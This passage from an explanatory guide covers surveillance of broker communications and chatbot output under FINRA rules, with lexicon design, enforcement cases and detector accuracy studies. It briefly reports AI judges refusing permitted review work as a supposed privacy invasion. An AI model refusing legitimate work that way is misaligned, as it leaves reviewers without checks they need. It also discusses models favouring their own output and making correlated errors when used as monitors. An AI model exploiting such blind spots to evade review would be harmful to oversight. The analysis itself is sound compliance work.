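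The marketing email is simple if everyone gets the same text. If a model writes a different version for each of 10,000 customers, a principal who approves the template has not seen the sentences that customers will read. Treating each version as correspondence because it has one recipient would be a risky reading of the rule, since the campaign reaches 10,000 people. The firm could let the model choose only among approved paragraphs, or have software check every version and a principal read those that differ most from the template.

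Rule 2210 doesn't cover the internal summary while it stays inside the firm, but if an adviser emails it to the customer, it becomes correspondence, which the rule does cover. The firm could therefore wait to check the summary until someone attaches it to an outgoing email.

### Blocking an output or reviewing it later

FINRA's categories set a minimum for brokers, but AI developers have no such rule. Both still have to decide which outputs to hold back when a detector flags them.

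In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the detector flagged 15 of the 20 violations and 300 harmless messages. If the firm reviews flagged messages later, all 20 violations reach customers and it can try to repair 15 of them. If it blocks flagged messages, only five violations get through, but 300 customers don't get a harmless answer. That is 20 wrongly blocked messages for each violation stopped. On these figures, blocking is worthwhile if

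harm prevented per violation ÷ cost of one wrongly blocked message > 20.

Only harm that later review could not have undone counts in favor of blocking an answer. If a wrongly blocked answer costs the firm and the customer $5 in time and annoyance, blocking has to prevent more than $100 of lasting harm per violation. A misstated fee may cause less than that, because the firm can find the error and refund the difference. A bad recommendation can easily cause more, because the customer may have sold other investments to follow it. The threshold rises as violations become rarer, because a larger share of the blocked answers are false alarms.

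A firm can block some flagged messages before release and review the rest afterwards. Suppose the detector can rank its flags by confidence, and the top 40 contain ten of the 15 violations. If the firm blocked those 40 and sent the other 275 to later review, it would wrongly block 30 messages instead of 300, or three for each violation stopped. The other five flagged violations would reach customers before a reviewer saw them.

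How much a delay matters depends on who is waiting. A quarterly letter can wait until the next morning. An automatic check of a chat answer may take a second or two, but a person may take hours, and the customer will leave. A firm that blocks a chat answer therefore usually has to replace it, either with a fixed text that a principal has approved or with a transfer to an employee. Queues also grow longer than their designers expect. FINRA's own reviews of advance filings took an average of 40 business days in 2023 and still took 17 in 2025.

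Chatbots that display an answer as they write it are harder to check before release. The software must either hold the answer until it is complete, which makes the chatbot feel slow, or check it in pieces. If it checks in pieces, it may release "this fund has never had a losing year" before the model adds the qualification or a worse claim.

Blocking a message by mistake can also cause harm. A customer who cannot find out a withdrawal deadline may miss it, and a user whose question about a drug interaction goes unanswered may turn to a worse source. These harms are easy to overlook because the review system records the block as a success and customers who give up rarely complain. A firm that blocks messages should therefore have someone read a sample of the blocked messages and check whether the customers eventually got an answer.

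When a firm reviews answers only after release, the harm from a repeated error grows each day until the check. Suppose a chatbot gives 200 customers a day the wrong withdrawal deadline. A firm that reviews its chats every five business days will have misinformed 1,000 people by the time it notices. For communications filed after use, FINRA allows ten business days to file, and its review took another 15 on average in 2025. On that timetable, the error would reach 5,000 people. A repeated answer can reach as many people as a mass mailing, so it should also be checked in advance. The firm can have a principal approve the substance of its answers to the most common questions and leave the rarer ones for later review.

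Some harm cannot be repaired, however quickly it is found. If a model gives a user working instructions for a weapon, a developer who finds the conversation the next day can close the account but cannot take back the text. It makes sense to check that kind of output before release, even if many answers are wrongly blocked. For a rude or sloppy answer, review after release is usually enough, because the developer mainly wants to learn how often such answers occur and correct the model.

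The right mix also changes as a system builds up a record. FINRA's plan for new firms suggests that reviewers of a new chatbot or a new version of a model should check much more before release at first, and less as the results come in. It also suggests counting the trial period from when customers start using the system. A firm that buys a chatbot in January and opens it to customers in June should count from June, since the earlier months reveal little about how the system answers real customers.

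## Building and maintaining a word list

A firm needs a detector to pick out messages, whether it blocks them or reviews them after release. A lexicon, or word list, is cheap to run and easy to explain to an examiner, but it finds only wording that somebody thought to list.

### How a lexicon matches text

The simplest entry is a single word. "Guarantee" will catch a broker's guarantee of a return, but also emails about car warranties. Firms refine their entries with standard operators. Truncation lets one entry match several endings, so "guarante*" also finds "guaranteed" and "guaranteeing". A combination requires two terms in the same message, and a proximity rule requires them within a set number of words of each other. An exclusion makes the software ignore certain text.

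FINRA's 2007 guidance names five features a firm should consider when assessing a lexicon system. One is a meaningful list of terms, which includes industry jargon and suits the firm's size, business, customers and locations. The list should be broad enough to flag a meaningful sample of messages, so one that rarely flags anything is a warning sign. A branch with Spanish-speaking customers may need Spanish terms, and a word-for-word translation of the English list is unlikely to be enough, because brokers reassure customers with idioms. The firm must also be able to review messages in every language it uses with the public. If the reviewer isn't fluent, someone other than the sender or recipient has to interpret the message.

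The firm should be able to keep adding and deleting terms. If a vendor runs the system, the firm should ask periodically how effective it is.

The system should also search attachments and identify those that could get past the search. In 2007, lexicon software could not read encrypted or password-protected files, and it missed text inside images. Software can now read many images, but a firm should still flag any file that the software cannot open, and a person then has to open it. FINRA's *BrokerCheck Report* on the brokerage Raymond James records a 2022 settlement of a case in which the software flagged hundreds of emails, but reviewers did not examine the attached trade confirmations. Brokers had written the confirmations themselves to conceal about $2.4 million in overcharges. The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings.

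Another feature is restricted access to the list, because a broker who knows the trigger words can avoid them. This secrecy can exclude sales managers, who know best how brokers talk and could suggest good entries. Compliance staff can still ask them for phrases without showing them the list.

The last feature is the ability to ignore the firm's own disclaimers. Otherwise, a search for "guarantee" would flag every email with a footer saying that the firm "does not guarantee" results. The safest method is to remove the exact footer before searching. Skipping every message with a footer would exclude nearly all of them, and ignoring the phrase "does not guarantee" everywhere would miss "My rival does not guarantee your principal, but I do."

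FINRA does not expect firms to read every hit, provided they record in their procedures why they leave some unread. A firm can therefore keep a term that produces many false positives and read only some of its hits. That is often better than deleting the term, because the firm can go back to the unread hits later.

### A small lexicon and six messages

Suppose a firm wants to find promises of guaranteed returns and starts with three entries:

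- "guarante*" within five words of "return*", "profit*" or "principal";
- "can't lose" or "cannot lose";
- "risk-free" or "no risk".

Before searching, the software removes the firm's footer, "Past performance does not guarantee future returns." The table shows the results for six invented messages.

| Message | Matching entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I guarantee you an 8% return." | guarante* near return* | Violation, flagged |
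| "You can't lose with this fund." | can't lose | Violation, flagged |
| "We can't lose another assistant before tax season." | can't lose | False positive |
| "Nobody can guarantee a return on stocks." | guarante* near return* | False positive |
| "There's no downside. Worst case, you get your money back." | None | Violation, missed |
| "Your form arrived, thanks." (with footer) | None | Harmless, not flagged |

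The list catches two of the three violations, and half of its four flags are false positives. These six messages show why the list is hard to improve, but they were chosen as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how well it would do in practice.

Firms want their brokers to write warnings like the one about stocks. The firm could exclude "nobody can guarantee", but the software would then ignore "Nobody can guarantee a return like we can." To catch the missed promise, the firm could add "no downside", but that would also flag "There's no downside to filing early" and still miss "Worst case, you break even." The firm could then flag "no downside" only when it appears near "fund", "note" or "stock". That would exclude the email about filing early, but also the promise the firm added the phrase to catch, because that promise doesn't name a product.

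### Nine years of flawed review at Raymond James

In 2017, FINRA fined Raymond James Financial Services $2 million because flaws in its email review system had left millions of emails without meaningful review over nine years. The firm agreed to a risk-based review of past emails and settled without admitting or denying the charges. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Fined $2 Million for Improper Monitoring of Employee Email Communications* places the failures between 2007 and 2017, so they lasted for most of the decade after FINRA advised firms to evaluate their lexicons periodically.

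Raymond James relied mainly on a lexicon to flag emails, which a team of registered principals at its home office then read. According to The DI Wire's *FINRA Fines Raymond James $2 Million for “Flawed” Email Surveillance*, the main list could not identify emails suggesting that a broker was in financial distress or was borrowing from or lending to customers. It also could not identify brokers soliciting trades in penny stocks (very cheap shares), which the firm prohibited. FINRA found that the firm knew or should have expected such misconduct to recur, given its size, structure, business and earlier disciplinary cases. A good first step for a firm is to run its current list on the emails from each past case and see which ones it flags.

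Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder* (2019) reports that Raymond James added and removed keywords only to reduce false positives and had no procedure for testing whether the list worked. Behavox sells surveillance software, so it has an interest in criticizing word lists, but FINRA also found that the firm had focused mainly on false positives and had not tested the system periodically.

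Reducing false positives is a reasonable aim, since each one uses up a reviewer's time, and FINRA also found that Raymond James had too few reviewers. The danger is that a firm notices false positives every day and may never learn of a miss. In the earlier example, the detector made 315 flags and caught 15 of 20 violations. Suppose the firm deletes an entry that alone accounted for 100 of the false positives and two of the violations:

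| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged messages | 315 | 213 |
| Violations flagged | 15 | 13 |
| Precision | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| Recall | 75% | 65% |

The queue is a third shorter and precision has improved, so a manager who watches only those two figures will think the change worked. Nine years of such changes could remove much of a list's value. Before deleting an entry, the firm should look up what reviewers decided about the messages that only that entry flagged. Here it would find the two violations, and could try a narrower entry that still catches them.

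Raymond James also applied its list unevenly. It left out some staff who serviced customer accounts, and it applied only part of the list to about 1,300 brokers whose branches ran their own email servers. These were more than a fifth of the roughly 6,100 brokers it had at the time of the settlement. The same email could raise a flag in one branch and not in another. Testing a new entry only on the main server will not reveal this, so a firm should send a test message from each server.

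Partly because of these surveillance failures, the firm missed a broker who sold about $1 million of fraudulent notes, and some customers lost heavily. At least 16 email threads contained evidence that could have exposed the sales if the broker's branch manager had reviewed them. It is unclear how much the lexicon contributed, because branch managers also reviewed emails by hand and, according to Behavox, the brokers themselves chose which emails the managers saw. A better lexicon might have flagged the threads, but managers might also have found them if they had chosen the emails themselves.

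### A banking list for brokerage customers

A list can also fail because someone wrote it for a different purpose. Merrill Lynch surveyed customers who had phoned its support centers, and some of them wrote complaints in the survey's comment space. Brokerages must report statistics on written complaints to FINRA. In a June 2026 settlement, FINRA found that Merrill had failed to report thousands of these complaints accurately. The firm had searched the comments with a list developed for consumer banking products, although it had another list for finding brokerage complaints in its other communications. It paid a $225,000 fine and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

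Customers of the two businesses complain about different things. A banking list might include "overdraft", "debit card" and "ATM", none of which would match "My shares still haven't moved to the new account." Customers also seldom use the word "complaint" when complaining.

According to Nicholson's *Mismatched Compliance Lexicon Led to Thousands of Unreported Complaints at Merrill Lynch*, the problem lasted from January 2018 to December 2023, and in 2023 alone customers wrote more than 220,000 comments. Merrill reported 2,423 complaints from these comments on time and failed to report more than 1,600 others. Over 85 percent of the unreported complaints had not been flagged. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Censures Firm for Unreported Call-Center Complaints* says that most of these were about service, but that some customers could not access their money or had experienced a security incident.

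These figures allow a rough estimate of the list's recall, which is rarely possible for a financial firm. If 1,600 complaints went unreported, there were about 4,020 in all. At most 15 percent of the unreported complaints, or 240, had a flag. Even if every reported complaint also had one, the list flagged no more than about 2,660, or two thirds of the total. The true share is probably lower, because readers may have found some of the reported complaints without a flag, and the firm's lookback may have missed other complaints.

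The flag also affected the people who read the comments. The system flagged any comment that matched the list as a "potential complaint," and Merrill's instructions for identifying complaints were clearer for flagged comments. As a result, staff frequently failed to recognize complaints that had no flag. They seem to have treated a missing flag as evidence that the customer was not complaining, although it meant only that no listed term had appeared. Human review adds little protection if the reviewer relies on the automated result. Merrill could have given readers one definition of a complaint for all comments, or hidden the flag until they had decided.

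Merrill found the problem and reported it to FINRA. It then reviewed the 2023 comments, resolved the complaints it found and removed the comment box from its surveys in January 2024. That stopped the reporting failures, but it also took away one of the ways customers could complain.

### How much lawyers thought they had found

Financial firms rarely publish their recall, so the best measurements of word searches come from lawsuits. US courts can require each side to hand over relevant documents, and lawyers have long used keywords to find them. Like compliance officers, lawyers have to guess which words other people used.

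Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied an archive of just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages) that a company was using to defend a large lawsuit. The company's two main defense lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned each request into searches and revised them as often as the lawyer wanted. Work on a request ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the searches had found more than 75 percent of the relevant documents.

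To estimate the true figure, the researchers took random samples from the unretrieved documents, concentrating on parts of the archive where they expected to find relevant ones. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that their own searches had missed the documents. For the 40 requests the researchers measured, precision averaged 79 percent and recall averaged 20 percent, with recall ranging from 2.8 to 78.7 percent. The recall figures are upper limits, because the samples did not cover the whole archive.

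The lawyers had little reason to suspect that the searches were missing many relevant documents, because they saw only the documents returned, and about four in five of those were relevant. Recall was also low when the lawyers ran the searches themselves. On five of the requests, they averaged 15.2 percent against the paralegals' 10.7 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

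Most of the trouble came from people using different words for the same thing. One request concerned an accident, so the searches used that word. People critical of what had happened called it an accident, but those involved, and perhaps to blame, tended to write about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the paralegals had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that led to relevant documents. They spent over 40 hours following one technical subject through the archive and found it under five names. The searches also missed documents because of misspellings such as "guage".

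The size of the archive made things worse. Some words matched more than 10,000 documents, too many to read, so the searchers had to require additional words. Blair and Maron show with a simple calculation what that costs. If 70 percent of the relevant documents contain one word and 60 percent contain another, and the two occur independently, only 42 percent contain both. The searcher also has to think of both words. If the chances of that are 60 and 50 percent, expected recall is

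0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.126,

or about 13 percent. Words on the same subject often occur together, so the real loss is usually smaller, but any additional requirement can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. Raymond James faced the same pressure to narrow its searches, because its volume of email was growing and it had too few people to read what the system flagged.

A lexicon can outperform a single search of this kind, because a message needs to match only one of its many entries. If each entry caught 10 percent of violations independently of the others, ten entries would catch 65 percent and 20 would catch 88 percent. In practice the entries overlap, because most of them catch the same blunt promises and miss the unusually worded ones. The 20 percent therefore does not estimate what a typical surveillance list achieves. The study's more useful lesson for a compliance department is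 that experienced people can believe they have found three quarters of what matters when they have found a fifth.

Salton (1986), who had earlier reported good results from automatic text search, accepted the two averages. He described the software as state of the art and said it operated like a typical system of the time, so the low recall was hard to blame on one bad product.

Word searches did better in later studies. *TREC-2006 Legal Track Overview* (Baron, Lewis and Oard, 2006) describes a test on about seven million documents from tobacco litigation. For each of 43 requests, two people played the opposing sides and negotiated a search, which could combine words, truncate them or require them to appear near each other. In the following year's test, Tomlinson (2008) compared the final negotiated searches with seven alternatives, some of which ranked documents by how well they matched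 the words of the request. None of the seven had higher average recall when each method could return the same number of documents.

That result doesn't contradict Blair and Maron, because a method can do as well as its rivals and still miss most of the relevant documents. The rivals were also 2007 search software, which was far worse than a current language model at recognizing a paraphrase. In the same test, Arampatzis and colleagues (abstract in NIST's *Proceedings*, 2007) found that exact and ranked searches seemed to find different relevant documents, and that combining them improved both precision and recall. That is a reason to keep a word list even after adding a better detector.

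The negotiation itself may have helped, because the side asking for documents had a reason to propose broader terms and its opponent had a reason to narrow them. In a compliance department, most of the daily pressure is toward narrower terms, from people who want a shorter queue. To counter this, a firm could make one person responsible for proposing new entries, using customer complaints, lookbacks and other firms' disciplinary cases. It should also record the reason for each entry, so that anyone who later wants to delete it knows why it was added.

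### Keyword filters on AI output

A language model rarely misspells "gauge", but it can phrase a promise in more ways than any list can cover. A list built from brokers' emails reflects how brokers write, so a firm that applies it unchanged to its chatbot repeats Merrill's mistake. A chatbot is more likely to write "this approach has historically protected investors in all market conditions" than "can't lose", and the longer phrase may be just as misleading.

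Unlike Blair and Maron, developers can easily produce test messages. A firm can have a model write the same false promise in 200 different ways and count how many the list flags. If it flags 90, its recall on that set is 45 percent. The figure may not hold for real conversations, since a model told to write violations may phrase them more openly than one that commits them by mistake. The firm still has to sample unflagged output to find out what the list misses in actual use. But a poor score on the artificial set is a quick warning, and the missed versions suggest new entries.

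Chatbots also make disclaimers harder to exclude from the search. A firm's email footer is always the same, but a model may write "no investment can promise a profit" in one answer and "returns are never guaranteed" in the next. The second phrase would match the small lexicon above, so careful answers would fill the review queue. The firm can tell the model to omit disclaimers and use other software to add an approved one after the search has run.

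A search can miss a listed phrase because of differences in characters or formatting. If the list has "can't" with a straight apostrophe and the model writes a curly one, a literal search won't find it. Formatting marks inside a phrase, such as those for bold type, can have the same effect. The firm should therefore convert the text to a plain form before searching. When a chatbot displays its answer in pieces, a phrase like "can't lose" may be split between two of them, so the software has to search across the break.

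A chatbot may answer in whatever language the customer uses, so a firm with an English word list may unintentionally serve customers in Portuguese, which the list doesn't cover. The firm can limit the chatbot to languages it can review, or translate the answers before searching them.

Exact matching still works well where the forbidden text has a fixed form. Account numbers, passwords and internal web addresses follow patterns that a rule can describe. A bank advising on a secret merger can search for the project's code name, which should not appear in any customer's chat. Rules can also check that required text is present, such as a disclosure with approved wording. A language model might accept a close paraphrase that an exact comparison would reject.

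A firm can also update a word list quickly. If it learns that its chatbot is quoting last year's $40 fee, it can add a rule within minutes to flag "$40" near "annual fee" while someone corrects the source of the error. The rule gives the same result every time, and a reviewer can see which words triggered it. It will miss "forty dollars a year" unless someone adds that phrase too.

These strengths depend on the listed text having few innocent uses. A filter that blocks every answer containing "kill" will stop a programmer from learning how to end a frozen process, and a restricted list that includes the retailer Target will match any mention of a target price. A firm can reasonably block an answer that contains a customer's full account number. For ordinary words, it is usually better to send the match to a reviewer or a second detector that uses the context.

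## Using classifiers and language models as detectors

Trained classifiers and language models can often catch a promise that a word list would miss, because they respond to a message's meaning as well as its vocabulary. Both score each message, and the firm decides what score is high enough to flag it.

### From a message to a score

A trained classifier learns from examples. The firm collects messages that reviewers have already judged, labels each as a violation or as harmless, and runs software that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its scores fit the labels. In the simplest kind, each word or phrase has its own weight. Suppose training produces weights of 1.5 for "downside", 1 for "worst case" and 2 for "money back", and every message starts from −3. The promise that the small lexicon missed, "There's no downside. Worst case, you get your money back," then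 has a total, z, of 1.5. A standard formula turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

The promise scores 0.82. An email containing only "money back" has a total of −1 and scores 0.27.

Developers now often start from a small language model already trained on a large body of text. The model converts the whole message into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and further training adjusts the model until those numbers separate violations from harmless text. The resulting classifier may give "you'll be made whole whatever happens" a high score even if the phrase never appeared in its training examples.

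A prompted language model can work without labeled examples. The firm writes out the rule, adds the message and any context, and asks the model whether the message breaks the rule. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. One rule in *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, forbids statements that imply returns are certain, such as "guaranteed profit" and "must go up", and requires the judge to consider the whole conversation. To get a score, the software can read off the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, or it can ask the same question ten times and use the share of yeses, so seven yeses give a score of 0.7.

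The firm then sets a threshold, and every message that scores above it becomes an alert. Suppose the detector in the earlier example, which flagged 315 of 10,000 messages, had a threshold of 0.9. Moving the threshold might have these effects:

| Threshold | Flagged | Violations flagged (of 20) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 40 | 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 315 | 15 | 4.8% | 75% |
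| 0.5 | 1,200 | 18 | 1.5% | 90% |

The right row depends on how many messages the firm's reviewers can read and how much harm a missed violation does. A firm that uses a lexicon can adjust this tradeoff only by adding or deleting entries.

The chance that a message scored 0.9 is a violation depends on how common violations are. Developers often train on equal numbers of violations and harmless messages, and in such a set a score of 0.9 may well mean odds of nine to one that the message is a violation. If only 0.2 percent of real messages are violations, the odds fall to 9 × 0.002 ÷ 0.998, or a chance of just under 2 percent. A firm should therefore set its threshold using its own messages, not the developer's.

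### What a lexicon cannot see

A language model can use the whole sentence, so it can distinguish a worry about losing an assistant from a promise about a fund. It can also read the rest of the thread, including the question a chatbot was answering when it wrote "No, that can't happen."

Context helps a model only if it can interpret financial terms. *ExpGuard* (2026) gives the example of "haircut", which in finance means a reduction in an asset's value. A general safety classifier may take the word literally and fail to flag a deceptive request.

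Language models can also do well at tasks that seem suited to pattern matching. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) compares a language model with traditional data-loss software on half a million emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The software found slightly more than 300 passwords, with precision just below 70 percent. The language model found over 600, with precision above 95 percent. People apparently mention passwords in too many ways for a fixed pattern to catch them all.

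### Measured accuracy on financial text

There is little public evidence on how well these detectors work on the messages brokers send, presumably because firms are reluctant to release customers' emails. *Maximizing Information Gain in Privacy-Aware Active Learning of Email Anomalies* (2024) used real email from a large financial company, but to find employees who sent messages to their own addresses. Most newer studies test detectors on invented conversations or chatbot answers.

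General safety classifiers do badly on such text. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four of them on 7,340 answers from financial question-answering systems. Testers had tried to provoke bad answers, and human annotators judged that 772 broke the researchers' rules. The classifiers caught between 1 and 12 percent of these with their standard instructions, and between 0 and 25 percent when the financial rules were added. Google's ShieldGemma did best with the added rules, rising from 2 to 25 percent, but it also began to flag 32.8 percent of a separate set of 649 ordinary business questions, when it had flagged none before. Developers had trained these classifiers to find things like violence and hate speech, so the result mainly shows that a firm can't reuse them for financial rules by editing the prompt.

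Larger developers' tools vary just as much. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 classifiers on AI-generated examples from eight fields. The finance examples concerned fraud, insider trading and similar misuse, and were paired with harmless counterparts on the same topics. Recall on the finance examples was zero for Microsoft's tool, 9 percent for OpenAI's newer one, 53 percent for Amazon's and 86 percent for the best, a small model from IBM. Developers publish these tools or offer them to customers, and the classifiers they run on their own chatbots may perform differently.

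IBM's model also had few false positives. Kang and colleagues give its F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

An F1 of 90.4 percent with a recall of 86 percent implies a precision of about 95 percent. If half the test examples were harmless, the false-positive rate was about 4 percent. On messages of which 0.2 percent are violations, the same detector would have a precision of only about 4 percent. A firm that buys a detector because of its precision on a balanced test may therefore have to review many more false alarms than it expected.

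Training a model on the relevant rules helps a great deal. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents to generate about half a million training examples for a small model. They tested it on 1,020 questions and answers labeled by three financial experts. On the answers, the model's F1 rose from 22.9 percent before training to 85.4 percent after. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1, working from instructions alone, scored 64.1 percent. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.1 may be smaller in practice, because the test questions came from the same process as the training data, which favors the trained model, and GPT-5.1 is no longer current. The study gives F1 without separate figures for recall and false positives, so a firm can't tell from it how many violations the model would miss.

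Dou and colleagues also adapted the classifier to ten policy documents from new sources and report that its F1 rose from 68.4 to 93.6 percent. All 100 test questions were violations, so precision was automatically 100 percent, and a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 100 percent. The reported scores correspond to recall of 52 percent before the adaptation and 88 percent after it.

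Violations that build up over a conversation are harder. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Between the Lines*, generated conversations in which a chatbot gives investment advice. In some, the advice becomes steadily more explicit. In others, no single answer is advice, but the answers together may suggest what to buy. The researchers, who work at the asset manager BlackRock, measured recall with instructions alone and with six similar labeled conversations added to the prompt:

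| Prompt | Explicit, 5 turns | Explicit, 10 turns | Scattered, 5 turns | Scattered, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone | 92% | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| With six similar examples | 92% | 83% | 83% | 84% |

Six examples are easy to add, and a firm can take them from its own past cases. But the gain may partly reflect better agreement with another model, because OpenAI models wrote the conversations and another OpenAI model labeled them. The scattered conversation printed in the paper consists of general answers about bond risk, yield and diversification, and many compliance officers would probably pass it. The study also does not report false positives, which matter because a judge that classified every conversation as advice would have perfect recall.

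Regulators' trials add little evidence so far. Greenberg's *FCA and Malted AI Small Language Model Experiment “Extremely Encouraging”* describes a test by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of a small classifier trained on 10,000 records. Malted AI, which built the classifier, claims that it missed no high-risk cases, but the article does not report how many there were. If there were 30, a detector that misses one in ten would still have about a 4 percent chance of catching them all. In the FCA's *Market Abuse Surveillance TechSprint*, participants used language models to filter false positives out of trading data. *ReguSim* (2026) tests four recent models on invented trading records and reports F1 scores of 61 to 71 percent. All four did fairly well on spoofing (placing orders that the trader intends to cancel), but three scored below 46 percent on pump-and-dump schemes, in which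 someone talks up a share to sell it.

### Evidence from legal document review

The law firm Redgrave compared a language model with an older machine-learning process on 45,004 real documents from opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 to be relevant. The language model had found 64 of these, a recall of 87.7 percent. Its precision was 28.6 percent, which implies that it flagged about 17 percent of the irrelevant documents. The older process had a recall of 64.4 percent and flagged about 8 percent of the irrelevant documents.

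In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) argue that this comparison was unfair. The older process counted a document only if junior lawyers had also approved it, and those lawyers had rejected 34 percent of the documents that the expert considered relevant. When the same lawyers' decisions filter the language model's selection, its recall drops to 59.5 percent. Cormack and Grossman developed competing methods, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the objection is sound. It also applies to compliance departments, where reviewers may dismiss a third of the real violations that a high-recall detector flags.

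The lawyers' disagreement also limits how accurately anyone can measure recall. The expert and the junior lawyers agreed on only 32 percent of the documents that either side considered relevant. In an earlier study, an expert who judged the same documents twice agreed with himself on only 60 to 81 percent by the same measure. A firm should therefore have two people label its test messages independently and settle their differences before it uses those messages to evaluate a detector.

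Language models can match people on some of this work. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares ways to pick out relevant research papers. Two human workflows and two runs of GPT-5.4 each found between 82 and 83 percent of the 316 eligible papers.

### Changes in wording and version

ShieldGemma's false positives jumped when only its instructions changed. A firm that rewrites a judge's prompt therefore has a new detector whose recall and false-positive rate it hasn't measured. A compliance officer who adds a sentence to catch one missed email might double the review queue.

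New versions can change results even when the prompt stays the same. On the finance examples in Kang and colleagues' test, recall was 14 percent for the first version of Meta's LlamaGuard, 83 percent for the second, 49 percent for the larger model of the third and 61 percent for the fourth. If half the examples were harmless, the second version's F1 implies that it also flagged roughly three quarters of those. A firm that upgraded from the second version to the third would have had fewer false positives and might not have noticed that it was missing many more violations. If an outside provider runs the model, the firm needs a contract that prohibits unannounced changes and should test each new version on a fixed set of labeled messages before relying on it.

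A language model used as a judge may also refuse to review a message. *Scout* (2025) reports that Meta's Llama models often treated analyzing Enron's emails as an unethical invasion of privacy. Software that looks only for a "yes" will record the refused message as harmless. It should instead send a person any message that gets a refusal, an error or a blank answer.

Firms sometimes plan to have people read only the messages the judge is unsure about. This would miss some mistakes, because Li and colleagues found that judges were often highly confident when they were wrong about scattered advice.

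### The ban on reviewing one's own messages

A broker who reviews their own emails has a reason to overlook violations. They may also miss violations unintentionally, because the reasoning that led them to write a false claim can still seem right when they reread it.

Under FINRA's 2007 guidance, people may not review their own electronic communications unless the firm's size or structure leaves no reasonable alternative, as with a sole proprietor. FINRA's Rule 3110 is broader and bars supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to someone they supervise, or having that person set their pay or decide whether they keep their job. If a firm can't comply because of its size or a supervisor's position, it must document why and explain how its arrangement still meets the rule's general standard. Firms also need procedures to keep other conflicts of interest from compromising supervision,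 such as when the person under review brings in a lot of revenue.

MCAP, a New York trading firm with about 50 registered persons, broke this rule from at least October 2017 to May 2024, according to FX News Group's *FINRA imposes $125k fine on MCAP*. FINRA found that the firm's written procedures did not identify who should review the messages of certain principals, and that it let some of them review their own. As a result, the firm failed to reasonably review thousands of messages. MCAP settled in April 2026 without admitting or denying the findings. The $125,000 fine also covered failures to supervise two lines of business.

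One former principal made material misrepresentations and omissions in at least 27 emails to companies whose shares the firm was sponsoring for trading. According to FINRA, these went undetected because of the lack of supervision over that line of business, so self-review may not have been the cause. The same person had used a colleague's login to submit more than 75 regulatory forms, making the colleague appear responsible, so a second name on a record is weak evidence that a second person was involved.

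### When the same model writes and reviews

Rule 3110's ban applies to people associated with the firm, so its wording does not forbid a language model from checking its own output. The reasons behind the ban still apply in part.

A model may favor its own text, even though it has no commission to protect. *UDA* (2025) compares how models rate their own answers with how other judges rate them. The differences on one set of questions range from −38 to +90 percent, so some models rate themselves lower than other judges do. A model can also favor text from related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, finds signs of this in nine of 12 pairings among models based on Alibaba's Qwen.

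These figures are easy to misread, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they are in fact better. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that without human scores, researchers may mistake a difference in quality for bias. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each judge's scores with a separate estimate of the answers' quality. Most of this research concerns which answers a model rates as better, so it doesn't establish that a model will excuse its own violations of a written rule.

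Shared errors are a stronger reason for caution. If a model has wrongly learned that a fund has no exit fee, a second copy will probably accept the claim. A different model may accept it too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base design. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, out of a maximum of 1. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

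A calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two detectors each miss a quarter of violations, and the firm reads whatever either one flags. If q is the share that each misses and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

q² + r × q × (1 − q).

| Correlation | Both miss | Combined recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 90% |
| 0.77 | 21% | 79% |

The second detector raises recall from 75 to 90 percent if the detectors' errors are as correlated as is typical of people, but adds only four points if they are as correlated as those found among models. The table is only an illustration, because errors in forecasting may not correlate in the same way as errors in spotting violations, but it suggests that a second model is a less independent reviewer than a second employee. A chatbot and a review tool bought from different vendors may even run on the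 same underlying model.

The comparison with MCAP is weakest when the reviewing copy has information that the writing copy lacked. A copy of the chatbot that is given the current fee schedule can detect that the quoted fee is wrong. It may also catch a promise that the chatbot made under pressure from a persistent customer, since the reviewing copy only has to apply the rule. This kind of self-review is a useful extra check, but it is least reliable for mistaken beliefs that nothing in the prompt corrects.

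A firm can use its own text to test whether a model favors its own output when reviewing it. Suppose experts confirm 100 violations written by model A and 100 written by model B. If A reviews all 200 and misses 30 of its own and 15 of B's, it may be favoring its own text, or its violations may be harder to spot. The firm should then have B review the same 200. If B also misses about twice as many of A's violations as its own, the more likely explanation is that A's are harder to spot. If B misses equal numbers of each, the firm has good reason not to let A review its own text.

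A firm should use a reviewing model from a different developer when it can, and should ask vendors which model their product runs on. A small company with only one suitable model is in much the same position as the sole proprietor. It can follow Rule 3110's approach to exceptions by recording why it has no alternative and what else it does, such as having people read more of the output.

### Combining a lexicon, a classifier and a language model

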